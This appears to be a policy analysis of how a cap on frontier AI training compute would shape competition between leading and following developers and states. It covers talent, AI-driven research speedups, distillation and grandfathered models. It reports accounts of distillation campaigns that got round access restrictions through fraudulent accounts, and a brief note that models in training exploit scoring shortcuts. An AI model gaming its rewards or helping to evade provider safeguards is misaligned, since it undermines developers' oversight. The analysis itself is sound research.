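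A low absolute limit would be hard to police. Larsen and Dean think that with extra safeguards auditors could keep errors to about 6 percent, even if companies try to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all a company's compute, the margin of error for OpenAI is about 105,000 H100-equivalents, twice the allowance in the table. Percentage limits of 15 or 20 percent don't have this problem, so auditors can verify them more easily, but they preserve the gap that a low absolute limit would close.

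Giving each company the same compute allowance would not give each country the same total. The United States has at least five frontier laboratories, each of which would get its own allowance, while a latecomer state might have one. Any company could also try to multiply its allowance by splitting up. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that the United States held 77 percent of the world's compute and China 12 percent, and argued that a larger total lets a country try more approaches.

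Leaders can use any compute they are barred from using for research to run models instead. Parrack puts American AI compute at nine times China's. If China used half of its compute for research and each American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have roughly 17 times as much left for deployment. Parrack counts this as a reason for Americans to accept slower research. An equal limit on research would worsen the position of a follower that cares about its capacity to run models.

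## Research talent, and AI systems that do research

Whitfill and Wu's formula for research effort has two inputs, research compute and labour, and a cap on training limits neither. Once developers train at the ceiling, they compete on data and methods, and finding methods takes researchers. With equal weights on the two inputs, having a tenth of the leader's researchers would hold a follower back as much as having a tenth of the leader's research compute.

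A follower needs skilled people even if it only copies the leader, as the slow spread of mixture-of-experts designs suggests. In Gan's model, better staff would speed up the follower's own research and help it close more of the gap each month by learning from the leader. Educating a researcher from scratch takes most of a decade, longer than acquiring chips, so a state that wants to catch up sooner has to hire people trained abroad.

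### Where the top researchers are

The usual way to count top AI researchers is to look at who gets papers into NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) treats researchers with accepted papers as roughly the top 20 percent of the field, because the conference accepts about that share of submissions. The tracker uses the country of a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for origin. MacroPolo, a think tank, has since closed, but in 2026 The Economist applied the same method to 600 randomly chosen papers, with almost 4,000 authors, from the December 2025 conference.

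| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | about 50% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% | 12% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Stayed in China, among those with a first degree there | about a third | 58% | 68% |

Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) gives the workplace shares for 2019 and 2022, and The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* gives the 18 percent figure for the United States. A count of papers at another leading conference, in The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026), shows a similar pattern, with about 32 percent from the United States and more than half from mainland China and Hong Kong together.

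China's share of the authors rose by almost exactly as much as the United States' share fell. Together the two countries employed 70 percent of the authors in both 2019 and 2022, and 69 percent in 2025. So China has caught up in research staff, at least by this measure, while the combined share of all other countries has barely changed.

The Economist also ranks countries by their number of top researchers. China has 2,152 and the United States 1,810, followed by South Korea with 244, Britain with 230, Germany with 210, Singapore with 157, Canada with 140, France with 103 and Japan with 76. These counts add up to more people than the sample contains, so the proportions are more reliable than the counts. No middle power has more than about an eighth of the American number, but all the countries outside the top two together have 1,801, nearly as many as the United States. If middle powers pooled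 their researchers as well as their chips, they would have a sizeable staff, though it could be hard to persuade them to work as one team.

Conference papers are an imperfect guide to who can build a frontier model. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need top conference papers for promotion, and that China's open-source culture may encourage publishing, while leading American researchers increasingly work in laboratories that keep their results secret. The count therefore probably understates American strength. It also weighs every author equally, but MacroPolo found that for a narrower group, roughly the top 2 percent, the United States was still by far the leading place to work in 2022. The conference accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, up from 1,428 in 2019, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, so the group counted as elite is now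 much bigger.

Staff lists from the laboratories are rarer, and they differ in the share of staff with Chinese backgrounds. The Economist looked at 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including some marketing and design staff, and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. Among NeurIPS authors at American institutions, about 35 percent had a Chinese first degree. By contrast, according to a leaked list, half of the researchers at Meta's new "superintelligence lab" came from China.

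### How many people it takes

DeepSeek is the standard evidence that a few hundred researchers can build a frontier model. If it took thousands of the best, most latecomers would have no chance of catching up. In a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart looked up the careers of all 356 people credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. They found affiliations for 271, of whom 145, or 53.5 percent, had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions. According to The Economist, no core contributor to DeepSeek-R1 had a degree from outside China.

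The claim that DeepSeek's talent is home-grown is weaker for its top researchers. Of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, only ten have spent their whole recorded careers in China. The 80 authors with any American affiliation are also the most cited. Most of the American stays were short, though. The first version of Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, which covered five papers, found that 24 percent of contributors had American ties, and that 63 percent of these had spent just one year in the US. A visiting year would show up in their data without producing a degree, which may be why The Economist's finding looks so different.

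The data also have gaps. Johnston and Zegart took career histories from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*. OpenAlex would have little record of an engineer who never published before joining DeepSeek. In addition, 85 of the 356 authors have no known affiliation.

Finding the people for such a team would be harder than paying them. At $300,000 each, the rate assumed earlier, 356 people would be paid about $107 million a year, or 7 percent of the cost of a run at 10²⁷ FLOP. DeepSeek recruited from a country that educates half of the world's NeurIPS authors. About 4 percent of these authors work in South Korea, which might mean a thousand people or more across the whole conference. A third of them would be enough for a team the size of DeepSeek's, but most already have jobs, and many don't work on language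 models.

DeepSeek also shows only that a few hundred people can stay close to the leader. Most of the methods in Barnett's list for DeepSeek-V3 came from other people's published work. Under a cap, a team that size might keep a follower within months of the leader, since following is mostly copying, but DeepSeek's example gives little reason to think the follower would overtake.

Anthropic, one of today's AI leaders, credits Chinese laboratories with "world-class talent" in *2028* (2026), its policy paper on US-China competition, and blames their lag on a shortage of chips. Anthropic was arguing for tighter export controls, so it had a reason to stress chips. But if it is right, a cap would remove much of what holds China back in training, and China already has the researchers to take advantage of it.

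### Pay, visas and going home

A latecomer might hope to bring its own researchers home from abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on 100 researchers from the 2019 sample who had undergraduate degrees from China and worked in the United States. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere.

The Economist found higher rates of return. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, 12 percent had returned to China in 2019 and 28 percent in 2025. Sheehan and Zhuang followed researchers who were already working in the United States before the worst of its tension with China, while The Economist's later sample includes recent graduates who had to decide during it whether to return. Fewer Chinese students are leaving at all, a larger change that neither result measures.

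The Chinese and American governments have both contributed to this. China's Qiming Plan offers returning researchers more than 700,000 yuan a year, about $100,000, plus research grants and help with housing. That pay is a third of the modest salary assumed above, so it can't be the only reason people accept. In the United States, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to China. Sheehan and Zhuang also cite a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the American government had racially profiled them.

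A few returnees can matter a great deal. Of the ten who went back, two founded companies and two took senior posts at large technology firms. One founder, Yang Zhilin, wrote widely cited papers as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon and then started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. A smaller state might be able to build a competitive laboratory around one such person if it also has the engineers and chips.

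India has had more trouble keeping its graduates. In 2019 nearly all top researchers with Indian first degrees had left the country, and MacroPolo found that only a fifth stayed in 2022. People with Indian first degrees made up 11 percent of the authors at American institutions in 2019, or about 6 percent of the whole sample. Researchers working in India make up half a percent of The Economist's ranking for 2025. India has plainly educated enough people to staff several laboratories, but most of them work for today's AI leaders.

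A cap might help such states a little. Sheehan and Zhuang suggest that Chinese researchers now have less reason to emigrate because they can work on frontier models at home. If the largest legal training run were the same size everywhere, researchers in Bangalore or Seoul could in principle do so too. But if the cap were high, a local laboratory could rarely afford a run at the limit, while a leading one could do many a year, so ambitious researchers would still have a reason to leave.

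### When models do the research

The labour in Whitfill and Wu's formula can come from AI models as well as people. If a model can do a researcher's job, a developer can add researchers by running more copies. Each copy needs chips, so labour and compute both grow with the developer's chip supply. Under the formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would then have a tenth of its research effort, even if their models were equally good and however easily labour could replace compute. Matching the leader's human staff, which could otherwise have made up for some of the missing chips, would no longer help.

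China would lose most if AI systems replaced human researchers. It has about 1.2 times as many top researchers as the United States, but Parrack puts American AI compute at nine times China's. If copies of a model did the research in both countries, China's small lead would become a ninefold deficit. Anthropic makes a similar argument in *2028*, where it expects that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" as models take over more of the research. A training cap would not prevent this shift, because the copies run after training.

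The strongest evidence that this has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts these estimates into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI.

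Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Followers are presumably among those developers, so knowing how to use AI for research may have become a trade secret. The released models also give a misleading picture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, but that the acceleration becomes clear when internal models are included.

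METR's tests of public models show that they help most on tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. On such tasks, which are largely software, this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The models did much worse on matters of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers, who considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

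Choosing what to work on looks more like the second kind of task. For now, a small group with good judgment can hand much of its programming to rented models, so a few hundred people can get more done than they did at DeepSeek. This helps followers that have some excellent researchers but few engineers much more than it helps a state that lacks both.

Google has given mixed evidence on how much AI speeds up its own AI research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some components with humans still involved. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build better AI, had been a major factor in the quality and fast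 release of the Gemini 4 models. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes this as models helping researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate data and find bugs.

The two statements may describe the same situation. The October report found that AI helps with components, and Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people. An executive in an interview also has more reason to sound impressive than a team writing a safety report, so the measured finding deserves more weight, although it predates the later Gemini 4 releases. AI has probably sped up research noticeably at one leader and less, or less measurably, at another.

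These speedups happened while training compute was still growing. The effect of a cap depends on whether AI research keeps accelerating when compute is fixed. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks that acceleration into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson thinks METR's report greatly strengthens the case for the first step. The second is less certain. Laboratories have roughly doubled their pace without running short of experiment compute, which rules out the most pessimistic views, but a shortage could still appear later. Davidson also allows that some methods may work only in larger runs, though METR found no looming bottleneck, which is some evidence that progress doesn't depend on them.

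### The 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make its successors more capable. He said that models can't yet build their successors without people but might be able to soon, and that a delay would stop each new model from immediately starting work on the next. The wait is voluntary, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposes broader limits in law, listing "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation.

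The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, far longer than the one Anthropic adopted, and that the company may lengthen its wait. Even the longer wait would do little for followers. Suppose each new model makes research a quarter faster than the last. A developer that waits 14 days to use a new model in its research loses just under three days of progress, and one that waits 90 days loses 18. For a follower six months behind, the shorter wait would make almost no difference, and the longer one would close a tenth of the gap.

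A delay before a developer uses its new model for research would help followers more if they could use the model for their own research in the meantime. Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models, so followers can't currently do this with its models.

### If followers can rent or download the researcher

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much access to a good AI researcher matters. The follower in the earlier example is six months behind the leader, gets 80 percent of its progress from the leader, and trails it by a factor of 1.7 in methods. Here, AI then doubles the leader's pace. Nobody has measured these effects under a cap, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

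| What AI does for the follower | Leader's advantage in methods |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.4-fold |
| Doubles the speed of its own research | 3-fold |
| Doubles its own research and how fast it learns from the leader | 1.7-fold |

Doubling the follower's own research hardly helps, because so little of its progress comes from that research. The gap returns to its old size only if AI also makes the follower faster at copying. That is plausible, since implementing a known method and testing whether it works is the sort of checkable task that models do well. But no model can copy a method that a leader has kept secret, and when research moves twice as fast, a secret kept for four months sets the follower back as much as an eight-month secret did before.

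The leaders do not rent out their best systems. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies have stronger models internally than the public can use and run them with something like 10,000 times more compute. Downloading a model avoids dependence on a leader's goodwill, but Anthropic believes that Chinese laboratories have started to keep their best models private. If so, the supply of good, free AI researchers may shrink as they become more valuable. Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define it as a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They expect that China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself. Few middle powers could count on doing the same.

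A compute cap would at least limit the size of any new AI system trained to do research. If the cap were low, the best systems for research might be models that leaders had trained before it and kept, so a follower's chances would depend on whether it could use those models too.

A rich state with few researchers gains the most from having a comparable model, because it can buy the chips to run it. Countries with excellent universities but little computing capacity lose their one advantage. Canada's lead over the United Arab Emirates in The Economist's ranking, 140 researchers to 28, could then no longer matter much.

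## Existing models, data and customers: what leaders keep and followers can copy

If the ceiling were below today's frontier, the best models when it took effect would be ones that nobody could legally build again. The MIRI draft lets their owners keep using them, an exemption usually called grandfathering. Scher and colleagues, whose ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP, count 50 to 100 models that developers had already trained past it by mid-2025.

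The exemption for existing models gives their owners a large advantage. They can sell a better product than any newcomer is allowed to build, and spend the income on staff, data and chips. They can also use an exempt model to write training material for new models, and run copies of it as researchers.

### A teacher that followers lack

Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP and a leader owns a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP before the cap. If a follower has equally good methods, the same public text and enough money for a training run at the cap, the leader's only advantage is its old model.

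The leader starts by collecting perhaps a million tasks. The old model answers each one several times, and the leader keeps the best answers. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter to produce a token, so if all the answers come to 100 billion tokens and the old model uses a trillion parameters for each token, generating them takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 2 percent of the ceiling and would cost about $300,000 at the October 2026 price of an H100, or somewhat more if the chips run below half speed. It might not count toward the ceiling at all, because the MIRI draft defines a training run as computation that optimises a model's parameters, and generating text doesn't change them.

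The leader then trains a new model from scratch, mostly on ordinary text, and adds the old model's answers towards the end. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the new model attempts tasks and the training reinforces whatever worked. The old model can also grade attempts that no simple program can check. The follower goes through the same stages, but it has to pay people to write example answers, or let its own model guess many times and train it on the correct guesses.

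The table gives each model's effective compute, measured with the methods available on the first day, assuming that using the old model is equivalent to having five times as much compute and that methods improve threefold a year for both sides. The fivefold figure is a guess based on the evidence below.

| Years after the cap begins | Follower's new model | Leader's new model | Leader's old model |
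|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| 2.7 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| 4.2 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |

The follower needs more than four years to match the model the leader already had. If the relation between compute and exam scores that Mertens and colleagues found holds here, then on the first day, on a test where the follower's new model answers half the questions correctly, the leader's old model would answer 83 percent and its new model 63 percent. The leader would still want the new model, because a model trained with a hundredth of the compute is usually about ten times smaller and therefore much cheaper to run.

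If methods improve tenfold a year instead, the follower matches the old model in two years. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.57-fold a year, it takes ten years.

The range in the bottom row depends on whether a new model can surpass its teacher. If it can't, the leader's new models stay at the old model's level until better methods can reach that level without a teacher. The follower gets there at the same time, so the old model no longer gives the leader any advantage. If each new model can teach a better one, the leader may keep some of its lead. There is a precedent for a student overtaking its teacher. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was once ahead of the larger Opus, and credits much of this to training on Opus's outputs.

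Aguirre's accounting rules would prevent the leader from doing any of this, since the new model would inherit the old one's 10²⁷ FLOP and exceed the ceiling. The rule would be hard to apply strictly, because text written by earlier models is now all over the web. Microsoft recently tried to train a reasoning model without any such text, but Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, doubts that it removed all of it.

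### How much ability distillation transfers

In a 2015 paper, distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to match the probabilities a large "teacher" gives to every possible next token. People who rent a model over the internet don't normally see those probabilities, so distillers now mostly train only on the text it produces.

Epoch AI compares DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models that DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's outputs. AIME is a school mathematics competition, MATH is a set of competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

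| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A student a fifth of the teacher's size gets nearly the same score on MATH but loses about a third of it on the other two tests. These figures flatter distillation a little, since the students could already do some of the problems. A better measure is the share of the gap that distillation closes:

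share transferred = (student after − student before) ÷ (teacher − student before)

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) applies this measure to a very small model, with under a billion parameters, that learned to write summaries. The student closed 92 percent of the gap with its teacher on getting the length right, but only 12 percent on staying faithful to the source.

Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of broad ability several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The evidence is scattered. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only 56 percent of the time, although mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of knowledge.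 Distillation saves much more compute on narrow tests such as MATH.

The factor of five in the worked case is therefore reasonable, but it is hard to say whether it would hold for a teacher that far above its student. *Rec-Distill* (2026), a study of models that recommend products or videos, found that distillation helped students of every size, but that less transferred as the gap between teacher and student widened. According to *DOPD* (2026), several studies suggest that a small student may struggle to learn from a very powerful teacher's output. However, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that a much better teacher usually helped more despite the difference in size, although on a few logic tasks distillation did little good and some students ended up worse than they started.

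Lambert reports the same problem from practice. The teams behind the open projects OpenThoughts and Olmo had trouble improving their recipes by switching to the strongest available teachers, and the best teacher was often a smaller, less obvious model. If a middling model teaches nearly as well as the best one, a leader's 10²⁷ FLOP model may give it little advantage over a follower that has any decent teacher.

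Distillation also seems to be getting less important. Beren, whose company Zyphra also distills other firms' models, says it mainly helps to get reinforcement learning started. After that, he says, the model has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's answers are of little use. DeepSeek's original R1 paper included a version trained without the borrowed examples, which worked, though less efficiently and a bit oddly. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert agrees that the gains are shrinking but thinks distillation is still very useful when a developer moves into a new field, such as the research-level physics problems on which American companies were far ahead.

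### Accusations of copying

Leading American companies say that Chinese rivals have distilled their models on a large scale. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It describes over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and signs of their infrastructure. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

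According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Toner told the Senate that Google had also reported such campaigns. None of the three companies that Anthropic accused had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

Lambert estimates that DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges would have made a negligible difference to its next model. The other two companies might have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to noticeably improve the last stages of training. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost $1 million, less than a tenth of the price of a run at 10²⁵ FLOP. Lambert calls this kind of copying a shortcut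 to more compute, and a compute cap might not count it.

The argument intensified in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that topped a ranking for web programming. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology, including from Anthropic's Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts called the accusations reckless and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. A Moonshot employee noted that Fable 5 had gone public only two weeks before K3 came out. Two weeks is too short to train a frontier model, but long enough to add some examples at the end of training.

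Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, also denied that K3 was a distilled copy and attributed its performance to new designs. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports his denial and says that Dean Ball of OpenAI, while attacking K3, conceded that distillation could not explain its performance. Ball's concession is probably the best evidence in the dispute, because it came from a competitor with reason to say the opposite.

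The American government went further in September. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese firms and calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of how they develop AI. Some details look careless. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. It also says Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train K3, which Lambert considers unlikely given the dates.

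China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless. It said distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Three weeks later, OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

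The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and they want government action. Anthropic used the campaigns to argue for export controls in its February post. Its policy paper *2028* says that tighter controls and action against distillation might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" for the United States and its allies. The critics also have interests, since Beren's company distills and Lambert has helped to build open models. Outsiders can't check the account data. Large-scale copying probably took place and helped some of the accused companies in the late stages of training, but it is unlikely to account for most of what they can do.

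Leaders can make copying harder. Google stopped showing users its models' step-by-step reasoning, and Lambert suspects it did so because of distillation. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) shows that a provider can alter the reasoning it publishes so that models trained on it perform worse, though earlier methods left visible traces. The three agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. Lawfare expects government measures to have little effect as long as resellers can profit from selling access. The now-abandoned export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models would probably have worked, but only because they blocked nearly everyone's access.

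For years, the owner of a grandfathered model would have to choose between selling access to it and keeping it private. Selling access would earn money but let rivals train their own models on its outputs. Keeping it private would mean giving up that income, but the owner could still use the model to write training data, as frontier companies already do with internal models. A leader with several old models could sell access to a weaker one and keep the best for writing training data.

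### Models that anyone can download

A follower can use an open-weight model without the leader's permission. If someone published the model before the cap began, copies are on computers all over the world and nobody can recall them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could not stop people from using such models. A newcomer could therefore start with a model that it would not be allowed to train.

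Suppose that in the worked case the best open-weight model was trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The follower can offer it to customers on the first day, which cuts the leader's product advantage from a factor of 100 to a factor of ten. The follower can also use it as a teacher. Lambert's experience makes it plausible that this gives the same factor of five as the leader's private model. If so, the two sides' new models are equally good, and the leader no longer gains an advantage from having a private teacher. An open-weight teacher is also easier to learn from, because the follower can see its full reasoning and the probabilities behind every token.

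Western developers train on text from Chinese models. The American company Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model itself but used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for an early part of post-training. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, points out that this was legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of their models. The essay also reports an impression that most American AI start-ups use Chinese open-weight models somewhere in their products.

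How much help followers get would depend on what developers had published by the day the cap took effect, because nobody could add open models above the ceiling after that. Companies change their minds about openness quite often. Epoch AI notes that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in 2024 called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" and that the company later moved towards closed models, while the Chinese firm Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek-R1. Once a cap looked likely, leaders would have a strong reason to stop publishing, and followers would have a strong reason to press for one more release.

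Large open models are also hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, more than the 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in the largest cluster that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored facilities. A poor state could download K3 in an afternoon, but would need inspectors' cooperation to run it at a useful speed.

### The limit on further training

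The ceiling would have little effect if grandfathered models could be trained further without limit. The MIRI draft therefore treats all further training of models that predate the agreement as post-training and prohibits any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. A run of that size costs about $150,000 at the October 2026 price, so most followers could afford it, and richer leaders could not legally do a larger one.

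The limit restricts owners of large models more, because training a bigger model takes more operations per token. At six operations per parameter per token, 10²³ FLOP is enough to train a model like DeepSeek-R1, which uses about 37 billion parameters per token, on about 450 billion tokens. A model that uses a trillion parameters per token could train on only 17 billion. Olmo 3's set of example answers came to 20 billion tokens, and Lambert considers 200 billion quite reasonable. The limit would allow even less training if regulators also counted the computation a model uses to generate its own attempts during reinforcement learning, which is most of the computation in that stage.

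Under the limit, a leader could make only small changes to its best model, such as adding recent knowledge or fixing faults. It could not put the model through another large round of reinforcement learning. Without the limit, a leader with a hundred times as many chips as a follower could do far more of this training, so the limit removes one of the leader's main ways to pull ahead.

The cap would also limit how far followers could improve open-weight models. Leaders would have finished their heavy post-training before it took effect, and some would surely rush to do more during the treaty negotiations. Open-weight models might not have had as much. A well-equipped follower, such as a large Chinese company, could otherwise train one until it rivalled the leaders' private models. With only 10²³ FLOP allowed, the gap between the best open model and the best private one would stay about as large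 as it was on the cap's first day. The limit would hardly affect the poorest followers, who lack the staff and tasks to use more than that anyway.

The draft limits each post-training run but doesn't say whether several runs on the same model count together towards the limit. If they don't, a developer could do one run after another, which would favour whoever had the most chips. Inspectors could stop such a series, because they may withhold approval from any run above 10²² FLOP.

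### Training data

Under a cap, the quality of training data matters more than the quantity. At the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses around six trillion tokens. Huang speaks of Moonshot training on 20 trillion and says that the world's usable text is nearly exhausted. A shortage of text would be a problem for developers whose runs kept growing, but under a fixed ceiling the amount they need stays the same, and a follower could probably find enough. Pilz and colleagues warned that the balance between competitors could shift considerably if one held most of the high-quality data.

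Leading AI companies pay for much of the expert data used to train their models. Firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor earn billions of dollars by hiring mathematicians, doctors, lawyers and other experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, mainly for American AI companies. Beren describes this as distilling people, and thinks Chinese companies then distill that expertise from American models because doing so is cheaper and easier than managing thousands of experts.

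The bill for experts won't fall as chips get cheaper. If a leader spent $100 million a year on them (an illustrative figure), that would be nearly 70 times the price of a training run at 10²⁴ FLOP. A follower with a few million dollars could afford the run but almost none of the expert data. This is the best argument for a lasting data advantage under a low cap. *2028* cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese companies use distillation to avoid investing in their own data pipelines. If leaders managed to block distillation, these companies would have to build the pipelines from scratch.

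But nothing stops them from doing so. Beren sees no shortage of Chinese experts who could do the work at the same level, and even Anthropic, in *2028*, lists "plenty of data" among China's strengths. Experts' time is also cheaper in most countries than in the United States. Much of the progress in data has been public, as Patel and Han's results on public text collections show.

Training environments may be harder to copy. An environment is a set of tasks together with a program that checks whether the model did them, for example a broken piece of software and the tests it should pass. Developers need a great variety of environments, and the checks must be hard to cheat because a model in training will find any shortcut that earns a good score. Beren considers this a bigger obstacle than getting example answers, and each company has to do the work itself. It takes engineers and experience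 more than computation, so a cap would neither help nor hinder followers in this work. Lambert judges from Chinese companies' published research that their reinforcement learning systems are excellent, which suggests that at least one group of followers has already overcome this obstacle.

Leaders also see what their customers ask for. Lambert says that finding good tasks is now often the hardest part of preparing training examples. A company with millions of users receives new tasks every minute, along with signs of where its model fails. A follower that distills the leader's model gets answers but doesn't see those requests. It can ask the model to invent tasks, and Anthropic reports that some distillers generate tens of thousands this way for reinforcement learning. Invented tasks are probably realistic enough for programming, but less realistic in fields where outsiders don't know what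 professionals struggle with.

Nobody seems to have measured how much usage data improves a model. Business customers often forbid suppliers to train on what they type, which limits the data's value. A follower with its own users in a particular country or industry might know more about their needs than a global leader does. It seems that followers could overcome leaders' data advantage with money and a few years of work. The advantage is likely to last longest against followers that have neither customers nor the budget to hire experts.

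### Keeping customers after losing the lead

Pilz and colleagues warned that leaders may have locked in their customers by the time rivals' models catch up. Their example is Google, which put its chatbot into its search engine and office software, so many customers would have little reason to switch to an equally good rival. Some leaders may also use their position to keep smaller competitors out.

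A low ceiling with grandfathering would give the leader time to tie customers to its product. In the worked case, it has the best product for 4.2 years. By then its customers may have connected the model to their files, trained their staff to use it and written software around the way it behaves. A follower that matches the old model in the fifth year has to persuade them to redo that work for something no better. It could cut its price, but the leader can spread its costs over more users.

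This argument rests on how markets tend to work, and Pilz and colleagues had no data on what it costs to switch AI models. Switching can be easy for software companies that rent a model through a standard interface, since they may only need to change a few lines of code and test the result. If Sequoia is right about American start-ups, many have already taken up Chinese models. MiniMax, a technically skilled user, moved to a new Claude model within a day, though it was harvesting training data and so isn't a typical customer. Large organisations are slower. *2028* notes that businesses have adopted Chinese open-weight models less than closed ones, despite the attention the Chinese models receive.

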